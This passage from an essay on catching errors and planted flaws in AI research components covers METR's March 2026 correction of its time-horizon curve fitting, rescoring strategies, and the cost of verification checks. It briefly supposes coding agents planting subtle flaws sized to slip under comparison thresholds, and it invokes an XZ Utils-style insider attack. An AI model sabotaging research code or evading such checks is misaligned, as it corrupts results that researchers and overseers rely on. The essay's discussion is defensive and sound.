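If agents write much of the code, a team should also record which model made each change, so that it can find that model's other work after discovering a planted flaw. The agents shouldn't be able to edit any of these records.

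### Rescoring, retraining and rereading

Researchers can correct an error in scoring or analysis by recalculating the results from the raw outputs, if those still exist, but a training flaw like the DeepSpeed bug requires them to retrain the model.

Some papers never used the component and only cite an affected result. For example, Prefix-RFT took its baseline from LUFFY, so its comparison can be fixed by correcting that number, without rerunning Prefix-RFT itself. Other papers mention an affected score only in passing, and their arguments hold without it. Someone has to read the citing papers to tell which ones depend on the score. Version records can't identify these papers because their experiments didn't use the flawed code, so they can be found only through citations.

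A team that recalls a flawed component doesn't have to redo every affected experiment. If the flaw can raise a score by at most two points and never lowers one, it can't have reversed a five-point lead, so the team can start with comparisons decided by two points or less. It can also redo a random sample. If it repeats 60 randomly chosen affected experiments and no conclusion changes, it can be about 95% confident that the flaw changed fewer than 5% of the conclusions, and can reasonably stop there.

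### METR's correction of March 2026

METR publishes one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the current set of 228 tasks. Each model attempts every task several times, METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail, and a program fits a curve to the results:

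$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $a$ sets how steeply $p$ falls as tasks get longer.

The program should have chosen the $h$ and $a$ that best explained the results. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), it also subtracted a penalty of $a^2$, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Such penalties, called regularization, are a respectable technique, but METR writes that pushing the slope towards zero had no good justification here.

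An invented example shows why this mattered most for the best models. Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks, and the curve has to pass through that point. With a slope of $a=1$, the curve falls to 50% at 9 hours, which is the model's horizon. With $a=0.9$, the horizon is 11.5 hours. Few long tasks constrain the curve, so a small change in slope can move the horizon by hours. For a weak model that solves only 10% of one-hour tasks, the same change lowers the horizon from 6.7 minutes to 5.2.

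METR corrected the program on 3 March 2026. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had published eleven days earlier, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. The 80% horizons, the task lengths at which a model is expected to succeed 80% of the time, generally rose.

Because METR had stored the result of every attempt, it could refit the curves without rerunning any model. It fixed the flaw by making the penalty so weak that it had no practical effect. A new evaluation would have taken far longer. According to METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation takes roughly 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks.

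The flaw was one-sided, since it tended to raise strong models and lower weak ones. It therefore exaggerated progress over time, and trends fitted before March need recalculating as well as individual scores. The effect on a trend is probably small. If horizons appeared to double six times in 24 months and the last value was 20% too high relative to the first, the doubling time would change from 4 months to about 4.2. (A 20% fall would do the same.)

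METR announced the correction in several places, but someone who had quoted 14.5 hours in a paper still had to come across one of the notices. The results page has a dated entry about a corrected regularization mistake "that affected our measurements", but it doesn't give the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists a "modelling error correction" and links to a public thread on X. The full explanation, with old and new values for all the models, followed on 20 March. The code and raw data are public, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

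*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR employee's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, shows how a text that only cites an affected result can handle a correction. The author had predicted in January that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, and now thought that was much too low. The post uses the corrected figure of 12 hours, and a footnote gives the old value, the new value and the date of the fix. The argument holds with either number, so nothing else had to change.

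After finding one mistake, METR looked for others. Fitting reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's by 40%. These changes are larger than the correction itself, and all of them fit within the 95% confidence interval, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The correction was still worth making, because the interval reflects uncertainty about which tasks METR happened to include and did not reveal a mistake that pushed recent models' horizons in one direction.

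METR also ran what was in effect a property check, since better results should never lower a model's score. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model occasionally fails very easy tasks, and those failures make the curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. The corrected program still has this weakness, which comes from the choice of curve. METR has published the limitation without changing the method.

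### Costs and objections

These checks slow research down. METR spends one to two weeks on each model, partly because several people check runs that might contain cheating, although the runs themselves need only about a day in theory. A student testing a rough idea shouldn't have to commission a second scorer. Checks that take this much work make sense for the few components behind a published ranking or a decision to release a model. Saving versions, settings and outputs takes little effort by comparison if the software does it automatically.

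False alarms are a more awkward problem, because serious flaws are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 components have a serious flaw, and a check catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the sound components. It will raise 9 real alarms and about 50 false ones. With more than five false alarms for every real one, people soon stop investigating them. Checking a component against a second implementation is especially prone to false alarms, because two correct programs can differ for good reasons, as the three versions of MMLU did.

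Loosening a check reduces false alarms but lets larger planted flaws pass. In Cho's DeepSpeed test, the faulty weights were so much further off than the repaired ones that almost any threshold between the two would separate them. But where correct programs ordinarily differ by 0.5 points, an agent could plant a flaw that changes the result by 0.4 points and no comparison would flag it.

Someone also has to decide what each alarm means, and often only one or two people understand a component well enough. A reviewer of METR's program had to know that the curve wasn't supposed to have a penalty, and a reviewer of the ROUGE package had to know which setting the 1.2 belonged to. Alarms go unexamined while those people are busy, and if they leave, nobody can tell whether an odd line of code is deliberate. They are also the people a patient attacker would most want to win over or replace, as Jia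 Tan did at XZ Utils.

A written definition of what the component should calculate, with a few examples worked out by hand, lets an outsider check the code and gives whoever writes a second version something to work from other than the first. The definition has to be clear, since the agents in Ron and colleagues' experiment tended to fail together where their specification was unclear.
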